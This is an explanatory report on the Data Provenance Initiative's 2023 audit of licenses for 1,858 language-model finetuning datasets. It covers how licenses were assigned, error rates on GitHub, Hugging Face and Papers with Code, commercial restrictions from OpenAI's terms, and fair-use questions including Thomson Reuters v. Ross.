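# The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit of dataset licensing and attribution

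## What did the audit examine, and how did it decide which license a dataset has?

The Data Provenance Initiative is a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, centered on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that traces where language models' training data comes from and on what terms people may use it. In October 2023 the group published its audit of 1,858 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). For each dataset, the auditors looked up the license its creators had stated and compared it with the license listed on the websites where developers usually find such data. Very often the website listed no license or a different one. The auditors use "data provenance" to mean a dataset's sources, creators, license history and characteristics.

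### Finetuning data, licenses and aggregators

A developer first pretrains a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, so that the model can continue any piece of writing. The developer then finetunes the model in a much shorter round of training on examples of a chosen kind, such as questions with answers or instructions with good responses. A finetuning dataset is a set of such examples.

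These examples were created to train models, unlike most web text. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, is typical. Its makers took paragraphs from popular Wikipedia articles and hired crowdworkers, who wrote more than 100,000 questions that the paragraphs answer. The dataset therefore combines existing text by other people with new questions and answers that its makers commissioned.

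The license mostly concerns that newer layer. Copyright automatically gives authors exclusive rights in their work, and a license lets others use it on stated conditions. Programmers developed many of the common licenses, such as the MIT License and the Apache License, for software. The Creative Commons licenses, used for text, pictures and much else, combine standard conditions: BY requires credit to the creator, NC rules out commercial use, and SA, for "share-alike", requires copies and adaptations to carry the same license. Dataset makers choose from these existing licenses, and the fit is sometimes odd. Anthropic, for instance, released its well-known set of human judgments about chatbot answers under the MIT License.

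Developers usually get finetuning datasets from aggregators rather than from each dataset's creators. An aggregator is a site that hosts or lists datasets along with some facts about them. The audit compares three aggregators. GitHub hosts software repositories, many of which also contain data. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, each with its own page. Papers with Code was an index that linked research papers to their code and data.

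Developers also repackage older datasets. One team converts dozens or hundreds of them to a common format and releases them as a collection, which another team later adds to a larger one. Each time, someone has to copy the credits and license terms by hand. According to Longpre and colleagues, repackagers frequently replace a share-alike license with stricter or looser terms, and the original sources of the text are often lost after a few rounds because each new paper cites the previous collection rather than the datasets in it.

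### Who did the audit, and why in 2023

Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari led the work. MIT News describes Longpre as a graduate student in the MIT Media Lab and Mahari as an MIT graduate student who was also studying for a law degree at Harvard. Longpre built the code and ran the manual annotation, while Mahari led the legal analysis and designed the scheme for annotating licenses. Nathan Khazam led the team that applied the scheme. The preprint has eighteen authors from thirteen institutions, including Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab Cohere for AI.

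The audit came when it did largely because finetuning data had become cheap to make. In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how a Stanford group had made 52,000 training examples for less than $500 by having one of OpenAI's models write them. Other groups soon published variants. Meanwhile, large developers were disclosing less about their data. Longpre and colleagues note that the technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 did not cite their training datasets at all. Copyright suits over AI training were also beginning, such as the one that the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad brought against OpenAI in June 2023. Those suits concern scraped works more than purpose-made datasets, but a company worried about scraped works had reason to ask about purpose-made datasets too, and could not easily look up the answer.

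The preprint came out on October 25, 2023. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version on August 30, 2024, under the shorter title *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

### The sample

The 1,858 datasets come from 44 collections. Experts on the team chose the collections because they were popular with people who finetune language models, so the datasets are not a random sample of those on any aggregator. The team left out datasets related to benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to test models. It did not remove duplicates, so the audit can count an older dataset twice if two collections each include a version of it.

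The collections differ enormously in size, and five of them supply nearly everything:

| Collection | Contents | Datasets | Share of 1,858 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xP3x | Language tasks in many languages | 467 | 25% |
| Flan Collection | Older language tasks rewritten as instructions | 450 | 24% |
| Tasksource Instruct | Older language tasks in a common instruction format | 288 | 16% |
| CommitPackFT | Changes to program code, with the programmers' notes on them | 277 | 15% |
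| Tasksource Symbol-Tuning | Tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of the usual labels | 229 | 12% |
| The other 39 collections | | 147 | 8% |

The five rows add up to 1,711 datasets, or 92% of the sample. (This total is calculated from the auditors' table of collections; they don't report it themselves.) The other 39 collections average fewer than four datasets each and include most of the names that a reader of AI news in 2023 would have recognized. Alpaca, with 52,002 examples, counts the same as each of the 277 datasets in CommitPackFT.

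Any percentage in the audit that counts datasets therefore describes the five big packages far more than the rest of the field. The entries also aren't independent. The volunteers went through roughly 500 academic papers to trace the sources of all 1,858 datasets, so each paper accounts for three or four entries on average, and a mistake about one paper's license could be repeated in all of its entries.

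Some of the auditors also helped create the large collections they audited. Longpre is first author of the paper on the Flan Collection. Niklas Muennighoff is first author of the papers behind xP3x and CommitPackFT, and Damien Sileo, who linked the datasets to their aggregator pages for the audit, created the Tasksource framework. This helps accuracy, since few people can know better what went into these collections, but it weakens coverage, because the datasets counted as "popular" were partly those popular among the people choosing them.

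### From scattered statements to one license

The core of the audit is manual. Legal practitioners helped to design the workflow, and it runs as follows.

1. The annotator gathers every license statement that exists for the dataset, whether on an aggregator, in the paper or in the collection that includes it.
2. Among these, the annotator looks for a license that the authors gave to the data. A license for the accompanying code does not count.
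3. The annotator identifies the type. Most are standard licenses with a name and version number, but 9.6% of the recorded ones are "custom", with terms particular to the dataset. If the annotator finds no license for the data, the dataset goes down as unspecified.
4. The license then goes into categories according to three questions. Which uses does it permit? Does it require attribution? Does it require share-alike?
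5. If a dataset has several licenses, the strictest one decides the category.
6. Finally the annotator traces the text to its original sources, which may be a website, a set of exams or another model.

The first question in step 4 sorts datasets into four categories, and most of the audit's results depend on them. A license is commercial if it permits commercial use, non-commercial if it forbids it, and academic-only if it limits use to academic work. The auditors usually group the last two together, because the difference will seldom matter to a developer. The fourth category, unspecified, means that a person searched for a license and found none. The dataset's creators may have meant to impose no conditions, or may not have thought about it.

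When a dataset has conflicting license statements, the auditors put it in the more restrictive category. This suits a cautious company but will make some datasets look more closed than their makers intended. The auditors also record the license that a dataset's makers stated without checking whether they were entitled to state it. They assume that the makers hold some copyright in what they added to the dataset, and they warn that the audit's labels are not legal advice.

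### A worked example: Alpaca

Alpaca is small enough to follow through all six steps, and messier than one would expect from a single data file.

The Stanford group keeps Alpaca's code and data in one GitHub repository but licenses them separately. The code is under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and the data is under CC BY-NC 4.0. The repository's README links to both licenses. The group also states there that the dataset is for non-commercial use only, and that people should not use models trained on it outside research. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository's license as Apache 2.0, so anyone who copies this entry into a catalog of datasets will wrongly file Alpaca as commercial.

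Step 2 is meant for this situation, but the same repository contains two more documents that give the data other licenses. *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, is a datasheet (a standard questionnaire about a dataset), and it gives the license as ODC-By, an open-data license that requires attribution and allows commercial use. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, a short description of the finetuned model, lists both code and data under Apache 2.0. The people who made the dataset have therefore given it three different licenses.

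The auditors list Alpaca as CC BY-NC 4.0. Their table does not show whether an annotator opened the datasheet or the model card, but the result would be the same either way, because the auditors apply the strictest license and CC BY-NC is the only one of the three candidates that forbids commercial use. For the rest of step 4, the license requires attribution but not share-alike. Its standard text defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which leaves some room for argument about, say, a company's research department.

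Step 6 requires the group's account of its method. Taori and colleagues started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They gave some of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, as samples and prompted it to produce more. Nearly all of Alpaca is therefore synthetic data, text that a model wrote. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models with its output. The auditors count such terms as a non-commercial license, a decision they call disputed. The Stanford group gave three reasons for ruling out commercial use of the Alpaca model: OpenAI's terms, the non-commercial license of LLaMA, the Meta model that the group had finetuned, and the lack of adequate safety measures. Only the first concerns the dataset. A developer who trained a model other than LLaMA on the same 52,000 examples would not be subject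 to LLaMA's license but would still face the question about OpenAI's terms.

### What people filled in and what software filled in

People decided which license each dataset has, but the auditors used software for much of the remaining information. Scripts copied license labels from Hugging Face and GitHub so that the audit could compare them with its own. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, supplied publication dates and citation counts. Other scripts measured the length of the examples in characters rather than in the word fragments that language models process, because the software that splits text into fragments handles some languages and writing systems much less efficiently than others.

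The auditors used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to help with two fields, topics and sources. For topics, they drew 100 random examples from each dataset and prompted the model to suggest up to ten subjects that the text discussed. For sources, doctoral students and postdocs read the papers and recorded where the text came from, whether a machine or a template had generated any of it, and whether human annotators had taken part. The auditors also split each paper into 4,000-character chunks and had GPT-4 list any sources mentioned in each chunk, in case the readers had missed one. Errors by GPT-4 could therefore distort what the audit reports about topics and, to a lesser degree, sources, but not the license categories.

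Researchers who label material by hand commonly give some of the same items to two people independently and report how often they agree. Neither the main text of the audit nor the preprint's appendix on data collection includes such a figure. Annotators could have disagreed on datasets like Alpaca, where one who stopped at the model card would have chosen a different license from one who stopped at the README. The auditors judged the aggregators against their own labels, but nobody outside the team can tell from the paper how reliable those labels are.

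### The Explorer and the Card

The auditors released their records along with two tools. The Data Provenance Explorer is a website where developers can filter the datasets by license, source, language, task and other properties. Users make the legal judgments themselves. A company that takes OpenAI's terms seriously can exclude every dataset containing OpenAI output, while a university lab that doesn't can keep them. Developers can also include or exclude datasets with unspecified licenses, depending on their jurisdiction and tolerance for risk.

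The Data Provenance Card documents a selection of datasets. Software generates it from the audit's database, and the auditors liken it to a bibliography. It lists each dataset's creators, with links to papers, repositories and copies on aggregators; its licenses; the human or machine sources of its text; and descriptive facts such as languages, tasks, format and date.

Some years before the audit, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed the datasheet, a list of questions that the makers of a dataset answer in prose for other people to read. Alpaca's datasheet illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of the form. Taori and colleagues explain why they made the dataset, admit that some of the generated instructions may have no sensible answer, and name the people who maintain it. They also write that nobody may use the data commercially to compete with OpenAI, but a few questions later they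 answer "no" when asked whether third parties have imposed any restrictions. An attentive reader will notice the contradiction, but a developer with 300 datasets to check will not read a datasheet for each one.

A Card has fixed fields, so a program can search and sort it, and anyone merging two collections can combine their Cards by concatenating them. The Card links to the original datasets' documentation instead of replacing it. Those links matter because the Card has no fields for a dataset maker's reasons or for warnings about bad examples.

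## How often were the listed licenses missing or wrong?

After assigning every dataset a license use category, the auditors compared that category with the listing on each aggregator. The omission rate is the share of datasets for which a site shows no license. The mismatch rate is the share that a site puts in a different category from the auditors, counting blanks as well as wrong labels. Most of the confusion about the audit's results comes from conflating these two rates.

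### The counts

Longpre and colleagues published the full cross-tabulation for the three sites. In the version below, each row is a kind of listing and each column is a category the auditors chose.

| Listing on the site | Commercial | Unspecified | Non-commercial | Academic-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: commercial | 349 | 112 | 49 | 9 | 519 |
| GitHub: blank | 507 | 458 | 303 | 71 | 1,339 |
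| Hugging Face: commercial | 176 | 164 | 113 | 9 | 462 |
| Hugging Face: blank | 677 | 395 | 152 | 65 | 1,289 |
| Hugging Face: non-commercial | 1 | 6 | 80 | 2 | 89 |
| Hugging Face: academic-only | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Papers with Code: commercial | 313 | 31 | 2 | 5 | 351 |
| Papers with Code: blank | 520 | 523 | 191 | 65 | 1,299 |
| Papers with Code: non-commercial | 1 | 1 | 157 | 2 | 161 |
| Papers with Code: academic-only | 22 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 47 |
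| All datasets | 856 | 570 | 352 | 80 | 1,858 |

No license was listed for 72% of the datasets on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. About 31% of the datasets still had no license after the auditors' own search. The auditors report these rates, as well as the match and "too permissive" rates below. The finer breakdowns in this section are calculated from their counts.

The auditors found a license for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had none listed on Hugging Face. They couldn't find one for the other 395, so as far as anyone knows, those had no license to list.

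License listings matched the auditors' category for 43% of datasets on GitHub, 35% on Hugging Face and 54% on Papers with Code. These figures overstate the sites' accuracy a little, because a blank listing counts as a match when the auditors also found no license. Such blanks make up more than half of the matches on every site.

GitHub's listings include no non-commercial or academic-only licenses. Open-source software licenses allow commercial use, so such labels are rarely needed on a site built for software. But without them, nobody could have used GitHub's license field to identify any of the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only.

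### What a Hugging Face label was worth

License labels on Hugging Face matched the auditors' categories least often. Of the 1,858 datasets, 569 had a label there. The label agreed with the auditors' category for 260 of those and disagreed for the other 309 (54%).

In 175 of those 309 cases, the auditors had found no license for the data, so it is hard to say whether the label was wrong. They accepted a Hugging Face label as evidence only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it, or if the page linked to a license for the data that they could trace to its authors. If a volunteer had copied the right license from somewhere the annotators didn't look, the audit would still count the label as a mismatch. *The Data Provenance Project* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the workshop paper that preceded the audit by a few months, was less strict and also accepted any license for the data that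 the Hugging Face page mentioned.

Excluding the 175 doubtful cases, 134 of the remaining 394 labeled datasets (34%) have labels that differ from the auditors' findings. Nine of these differences are only between non-commercial and academic-only. Three are restrictive labels on data open to commercial use, and the other 122 are commercial labels on restricted datasets. Between a third and a little over half of the labels on Hugging Face were therefore wrong, depending on how many of the doubtful cases, where the auditors found no license, were mislabeled.

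Commercial labels would have mattered most to a company looking for data, but the auditors agreed with the label for only about 38% of the 462 datasets labeled as commercial on Hugging Face. They found no license for 35% and a restriction on 26%. Only 17% of the unlabeled datasets were restricted, so within this sample, a developer who used only datasets labeled as commercial would have picked up a higher proportion of restricted ones than one who used only unlabeled datasets.

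GitHub and Papers with Code don't have this odd pattern. On GitHub, 11% of the datasets with commercial labels were actually restricted, compared with 28% of those with no license listed. On Papers with Code, the figures were 2% and 20%. Restrictive labels on Hugging Face were fairly dependable, since 93 of the 107 datasets that had one were restricted.

By far the most common mismatch on Hugging Face was that the site listed no license for a dataset when the auditors found one that permits commercial use. This happened for 677 datasets, or 56% of all the mismatches there. These omissions were legally harmless, but they affect cautious developers, who, as Longpre and colleagues point out, avoid datasets with no listed license because they can't tell whether the creators or the site left it out.

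### The "too permissive" listings

The auditors also report that the site's listing was more permissive than their own label for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These percentages match the counts only if the categories are ranked, from most to least permissive, as commercial, unspecified, non-commercial and academic-only. Under that ranking, a site that lists no license for a non-commercial or academic-only dataset is counted as too permissive.

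| Listing and auditors' finding | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, but the dataset is restricted | 374 | 217 | 256 |
| Commercial label, but the auditors found no license | 112 | 164 | 31 |
| Commercial label, but the dataset is restricted | 58 | 122 | 7 |
| Non-commercial label, but the dataset is academic-only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total "too permissive" | 544 | 505 | 296 |

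Blank listings account for 43% of the "too permissive" cases on Hugging Face, 69% on GitHub and 86% on Papers with Code. The more obvious error, in which the site offers the data for commercial use but the creators forbid it (third row), occurred for 122 datasets on Hugging Face (6.6% of the sample), 58 on GitHub (3.1%) and 7 on Papers with Code (0.4%).

The auditors rank unspecified licenses as the second most permissive category because, they reason, creators who attach no license have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use. A lawyer could just as well argue the opposite, since copyright reserves the rights in a work by default and someone without a license has no permission. Ranking unspecified as the strictest category instead lowers the "too permissive" rates to 9% on GitHub, 16% on Hugging Face and 3% on Papers with Code, so Hugging Face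 replaces GitHub as the site with the highest rate. The auditors' ranking also fits poorly with their own remark about cautious developers, because someone who avoids every unlabeled dataset will not break the terms of a restricted one whose listing was blank.

Some developers were wrong about license terms when they released their models. In their workshop paper, Longpre and colleagues mention LMSYS-Org, which described some of its chat models as "compatible with commercial usage". The group had built on Flan-T5, whose developers had finetuned it on some non-commercial datasets. The paper also cites MPT-StoryTeller, whose makers revised its license after release. These cases don't show that incorrect listings on aggregators caused the mistakes.

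### Code licenses mistaken for data licenses

Longpre and colleagues think most of the permissive labels come from honest confusion. Someone adds a dataset to an aggregator, looks for its license, finds one in the GitHub repository and copies it, without noticing that it covers only the code. This mistake is easy to make with Alpaca, whose repository has separate licenses for code and data.

This explanation is plausible, but it is the auditors' impression from inspecting cases, and they don't count how many errors it explains. Copying the wrong license produces a label, so it can't explain a missing one. At most, it accounts for the commercial labels in the second and third rows of the table, which make up 286 of the 505 "too permissive" cases on Hugging Face, 170 of 544 on GitHub and 38 of 296 on Papers with Code.

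Some of the labels the audit counted as too permissive probably weren't copying errors. For example, the auditors treated OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial license. If a dataset's makers generated it with OpenAI's models and released it under the MIT License, the audit would count an "MIT" label on Hugging Face as too permissive, even though the volunteer who added it had copied the license correctly.

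The explanation needs adjusting for GitHub, where there may have been no copying. A repository's owner gives it a license, and the audit's software reads that license as GitHub's listing for the dataset. If a repository contains little except a dataset and a standard license file, many people would assume that the license covers the data. The auditors require the repository to mention or link a license with reference to the data, so they would mark this dataset as unspecified unless they found a license elsewhere, and GitHub's label would be among the 112 in the second row. They concede that a company's legal team might be satisfied with such a license even when it is unclear whether it covers the code or the data.

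### The headline figures

The audit is best known for two figures that Longpre and colleagues give in the preprint's abstract, "license omission of 70%+ and error rates of 50%+". They repeat both in the journal version's abstract, written out in words. The omission figure is roughly right, since the omission rate is over 70% on GitHub and just under 70% on Papers with Code and Hugging Face.

The error figure is harder to check because the abstract doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. If it is the mismatch rate, the values are 57% for GitHub, 65% for Hugging Face and 46% for Papers with Code. The figure then holds for two of the three sites, but it consists largely of missing licenses already included in the first figure. If it is the share of listed licenses that differ from the auditors' labels, the values are 33%, 54% and 14%, and the figure holds only for Hugging Face.

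For the workshop paper, Longpre and colleagues drew a random sample of 84 datasets with Hugging Face pages and found that 49% had incorrect labels, usually too permissive ones. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the 54% in the later table. The two figures may not measure the same thing, however, because Longpre and colleagues don't specify in the workshop paper how they treated blanks.

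In the preprint's introduction, the auditors write that 66% of the Hugging Face licenses they analyzed were in a different use category. The table gives 1,203 of 1,858, or 65%. The one-point difference hardly matters, but the word "licenses" is inaccurate because 894 of the 1,203 had no license listed on Hugging Face. In slides for a talk in a Mozilla speaker series, Longpre and colleagues also count missing licenses as incorrect ones, writing that 65% of the datasets have "incorrect licenses". On a later slide, they correctly describe 65% of Hugging Face licenses as "missing or incorrect".

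Of all 1,858 datasets, 17% had a license label on Hugging Face that disagreed with the auditors', compared with 9% on GitHub and 4% on Papers with Code. According to MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, which left out the qualification, more than 70% of the datasets "omitted some licensing information, while about 50 percent had information that contained errors". This can't mean that half of the datasets displayed a false license on any one site, because if about 70% of the listings are blank, at most about 30% can contain a mistake. The auditors found a license for most of the blanks by looking elsewhere, so the information was often missing only from the site's listing, not from the dataset.

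### How far the rates carry

Each dataset counts once in all these percentages, so the five big collections dominate them. CommitPackFT, for example, splits one body of code changes by programming language into 277 entries. If those entries share a page on an aggregator, whether one person fills in the license field changes the omission rate by 15 percentage points.

The auditors don't break down their published counts by collection, so the omission rate can't be calculated with each collection weighted equally. That weighting would give the 39 smaller collections 89% of the weight instead of 8%. The totals do show that the omission rate for the five big collections on Hugging Face is between 67% and 75%, but the rate for the 147 datasets in the smaller collections could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

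The table has an entry for every dataset on every site, with no separate category for datasets that a site doesn't list. A dataset with no page on Papers with Code therefore presumably appears as a blank, just like one whose page has an empty license field. A developer learns nothing about the license in either case, but only the empty field is a documentation failure by the site or its users.

The auditors compared only the uses that each license permits, which makes the sites look more accurate than they were. The most common license in the sample, at 15.7%, is CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows commercial use but requires attribution and share-alike. If a site lists such a dataset under the MIT License, which also allows commercial use, the listing counts as a match, even though a developer who relies on it could republish the data under terms that the dataset's creators ruled out.

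All of these rates depend on the accuracy of the auditors' own labels. Their least certain label is "unspecified", which they gave to 570 datasets, since an annotator can overlook a license more easily than invent one. If a second search found commercial licenses for some of these datasets, some of the 164 doubtful commercial labels on Hugging Face would prove correct. The evidence that the 122 commercial labels on restricted datasets are wrong is stronger, because annotators had found specific terms for those datasets.

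## Which data are closed to commercial use, and do the restrictions bind?

The auditors labeled 46.1% of the 1,858 datasets as permitting commercial use, 19.0% as forbidding it and 4.3% as for academic use only. They found no license for the remaining 30.7%. A company that obeyed every stated restriction would give up about 23% of the sample, and one that also avoided datasets with no license found would give up 54%.

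The most common license is CC BY-SA 4.0 (15.7%), followed by OpenAI's terms of use (12.3%) and CC BY 4.0 (11.6%). Both Creative Commons licenses allow commercial use. OpenAI's terms are a contract, but Longpre and colleagues count them as a non-commercial license for simplicity. That choice affects nearly everything they report about restricted data, which includes both non-commercial and academic-only datasets.

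### Credit and share-alike

Data open to commercial use often come with other conditions. Longpre and colleagues write that 85% of dataset licenses require attribution and 30% have a share-alike clause, but they give 73% and 33% in the caption of their license chart. Leaving out the unlicensed datasets can't explain the discrepancy, because that would raise both percentages, not just one.

Most licenses require credit, but developers who train on hundreds of datasets often cite none of them or cite only the collection. Citing only the collection may not satisfy a license that requires credit to a particular paper or repository.

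Share-alike clauses cause more trouble because they can contradict each other. LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, is under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, and Dolly 15k, another instruction dataset, is under CC BY-SA 3.0. Anyone who adapts both into one new work must pass on LIMA's ban on commercial use, but Dolly's license forbids adding one, so no single license for the new work would satisfy both.

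### How restricted data differ

Longpre and colleagues compare the contents of the three groups as follows:

| Measure | Commercial | Unspecified | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per dataset | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Diversity of tasks | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Topics per dataset | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Diversity of topics | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sources per dataset | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
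| Languages per dataset | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Diversity of languages | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 103 | 91 | 1,581 |
| Synthetic datasets | 12.8% | 13.6% | 45.5% |

The diversity figures are normalized Shannon entropies, which measure how evenly a group is spread over categories. For k categories with shares p₁ to pₖ, the normalized entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k. It is 0 if everything falls into one category and 1 if all categories are equally common. For example, four tasks with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68.

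Restricted datasets cover twice as many tasks on average, but this partly reflects how the auditors count datasets. They count the Flan Collection as 450 datasets and Alpaca as one dataset with eight tasks. A developer can train on many narrow datasets at once, so the diversity of the whole group matters more, and the gap in that measure is much smaller (0.69 against 0.61). The topic counts are weak evidence either way, because the auditors limited GPT-4 to ten topics per dataset and most datasets came close to that limit. The average number of sources has a wide margin of error (4.2 ± 1.3), which suggests that a few datasets with many sources raise the average.

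Restrictions vary more clearly by task. They are most common for brainstorming, explanation, logic and mathematics, and creative writing, while data for short text generation, translation and classification are mostly open to commercial use. Among sources, material from governments and search queries is largely open, while exams, general web pages and model output are among the most restricted. A company limited to data open to commercial use would have plenty of material for classifying and translating text but less for training a chatbot to write long answers.

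The audit contains two different figures for answer length in restricted datasets. In the text, Longpre and colleagues give an average of 677 characters, compared with 103 for commercial datasets, but their table lists the restricted figure as 1,581 ± 966.

One dataset probably accounts for the difference. TinyStories consists of short children's stories written by OpenAI's models, yet the auditors list its average answer at 194,000 characters, which must be an error or a quirk of formatting. Adding one such entry to 213 datasets that average 677 characters would raise the mean to about 1,581. For this explanation to hold, the table would have to cover only about half of the 432 restricted datasets, perhaps because the auditors merged similar entries. If the margin of 3.4 percentage points on the synthetic share is a standard error, it is also consistent with a group of 214.

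TinyStories must be in the restricted group, because the averages for the other two groups are too low to include it. Its own license, CDLA Sharing 1.0, permits commercial use, so the auditors must have put it there because of how they treated OpenAI's terms.

### Languages and countries

Longpre and colleagues' breakdown by language family only weakly supports the claim in their abstract that closed datasets monopolize lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training. More than 35% of the datasets in the Turkic, Sino-Tibetan, Japonic and Indo-European families are restricted, but these families include Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of text. Much of the data in the Afroasiatic family and in the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, is permissively licensed. Programming languages are the most open, with 78% of datasets available for commercial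 use, because dataset makers can easily select GitHub repositories with permissive licenses.

Many languages hardly appear in the datasets at all, which is a bigger problem for them than restrictions on commercial use. To score each country, the auditors multiply the share of its people who speak a language by the number of datasets containing that language, then add up the results for all its languages. English-speaking and Western European countries score highest, while Asian, African and South American countries have sparse coverage or none. Longpre and colleagues say that even text in Global South languages almost always comes from North American or European creators and websites, though this is hard to measure precisely.

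### How much of the divide comes from OpenAI's terms?

Longpre and colleagues describe a "sharp and widening divide" between open and closed data, but the evidence that it is widening comes only from 2023. Of the datasets released that year, 61% are restricted, compared with an average of about 20% for earlier years, none of which exceeded a third.

Part of this jump reflects greater use of licenses of every kind. Before 2022, between half and four-fifths of datasets had no license, but in 2023 only 12% had none. Among the 2023 datasets that had a license, 69% were restricted. If half of the datasets in an earlier year had no license and 20% of all datasets were restricted, then 40% of that year's licensed datasets were restricted. The rise from 40% to 69% would still be large, but it would not be a tripling.

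The sample also favors 2023 datasets used to build chatbots. Many datasets from 2023 entered the audit as separate collections because people were using them for that purpose that year, while older datasets mostly entered inside large packages of academic tasks. Alpaca and its imitators, which consist of OpenAI output, are typical of the 2023 group.

Reclassifying the OpenAI datasets would require the auditors' full records, but their published percentages give a rough idea of how much the restricted share depends on those datasets. Removing all synthetic datasets from all three groups lowers the share from 23% to 16%. Keeping them but ignoring OpenAI's terms would lower it to 13%, if those terms were the only reason any synthetic dataset was restricted. Many makers of synthetic data added restrictions of their own, so the true figure for ignoring OpenAI's terms lies between 13% and 23%.

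The auditors' list of licenses for whole collections shows how often they did so. Sixteen collections made outside OpenAI contain text from its models and have a single entry in the list:

- Nine have a non-commercial or academic-only license of their own, including Alpaca, UltraChat and Evol-Instruct.
- Four have a license that permits commercial use: Gorilla, Self-Instruct, TinyStories and Unnatural Instructions.
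- Three have no license: Code Alpaca, GPTeacher and ShareGPT.

A slight majority would thus be closed regardless of how one treats OpenAI's terms. But these sixteen collections contain only 30 datasets, and most of the synthetic datasets are in larger collections with mixed licenses. The makers' own restrictions are also not fully independent of OpenAI, since the Stanford group cited OpenAI's terms as one reason for ruling out commercial use of Alpaca.

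The divide is real in that many makers of the newest data did forbid commercial use, but its size, especially the 2023 figure, depends heavily on one company's contract terms.

### Does a dataset's license bind someone who trains on it?

A license matters only to someone who needs permission to use the data. Training a model involves copying the data, which normally requires the copyright owner's consent, but US law makes an exception for fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took and the effect on the work's market. Defenders of training on scraped text rely heavily on purpose, arguing that a novelist writes for readers, whereas a developer only extracts general patterns from the novel.

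Longpre and colleagues think the fair use defense is weaker for finetuning datasets. People create these datasets to train models, so a developer who trains on one is using it for its original purpose. Without fair use, the developer needs permission and can get it only on the license's terms.

The audit's example comes from SQuAD, where a Wikipedia paragraph explains that precipitation is water that falls under gravity. A crowdworker added the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with the answer "Gravity". The usual fair-use argument applies to the paragraph, which Wikipedia's volunteers wrote for readers, but applies less clearly to the question, which exists only for machine learning. SQuAD's license, CC BY-SA 4.0, allows commercial use, so the conditions at stake are credit and share-alike. The same reasoning would apply to a non-commercial license.

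The argument depends on the dataset's makers owning a copyright in what they added, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge needs checking case by case. A five-word question may be too short to protect, and a label such as "positive" certainly is. US law can also protect the way a compilation's makers selected and arranged the material, but this protection doesn't cover the individual facts. Ownership may be unclear even for longer annotations, because US freelancers generally own what they write unless they sign the rights away.

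Share-alike clauses apply to adaptations of the data, and nobody has settled whether a trained model is an adaptation. If it isn't, a developer who trains on SQuAD need not release the model under SQuAD's license. The same argument doesn't work against a ban on commercial use, which applies to copying the data. Some newer licenses avoid the question of adaptation by mentioning model training explicitly, but Longpre and colleagues found that most dataset makers still used conventional licenses.

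Whether the restrictions bind also depends on the country. The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but it allows text and data mining under conditions such as lawful access. It also gives makers of databases a separate right, which might protect a dataset whose entries are too short for copyright.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The US case closest to these questions concerns a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database with headnotes, or short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) recounts that the company refused to license its content to Ross Intelligence, a startup building a rival tool. Ross then bought about 25,000 "Bulk Memos" from the firm LegalEase and trained its search tool on them. According to the 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware,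 the memos were legal questions with good and bad answers, which lawyers had written using Westlaw's headnotes.

The memos look much like a finetuning dataset. SQuAD also pairs questions with answers, and several collections in the audit rank answers to the same question.

Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025 and rejected its fair-use defense. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision on September 29, 2026. This was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

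Two parts of the case help dataset makers. The appeals court held that the headnotes are copyrightable even though they are short and often stay close to a judge's own words, which makes it easier to argue that short annotations deserve protection too. The holding is controversial, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Judge Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. This helps makers who give their datasets away, because a developer might otherwise argue that they have no sales to lose.

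But the case did not test a dataset maker's license. Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes, and LegalEase had sold Ross the memos. For SQuAD, the equivalent plaintiff would be a Wikipedia contributor rather than the researchers who commissioned the questions.

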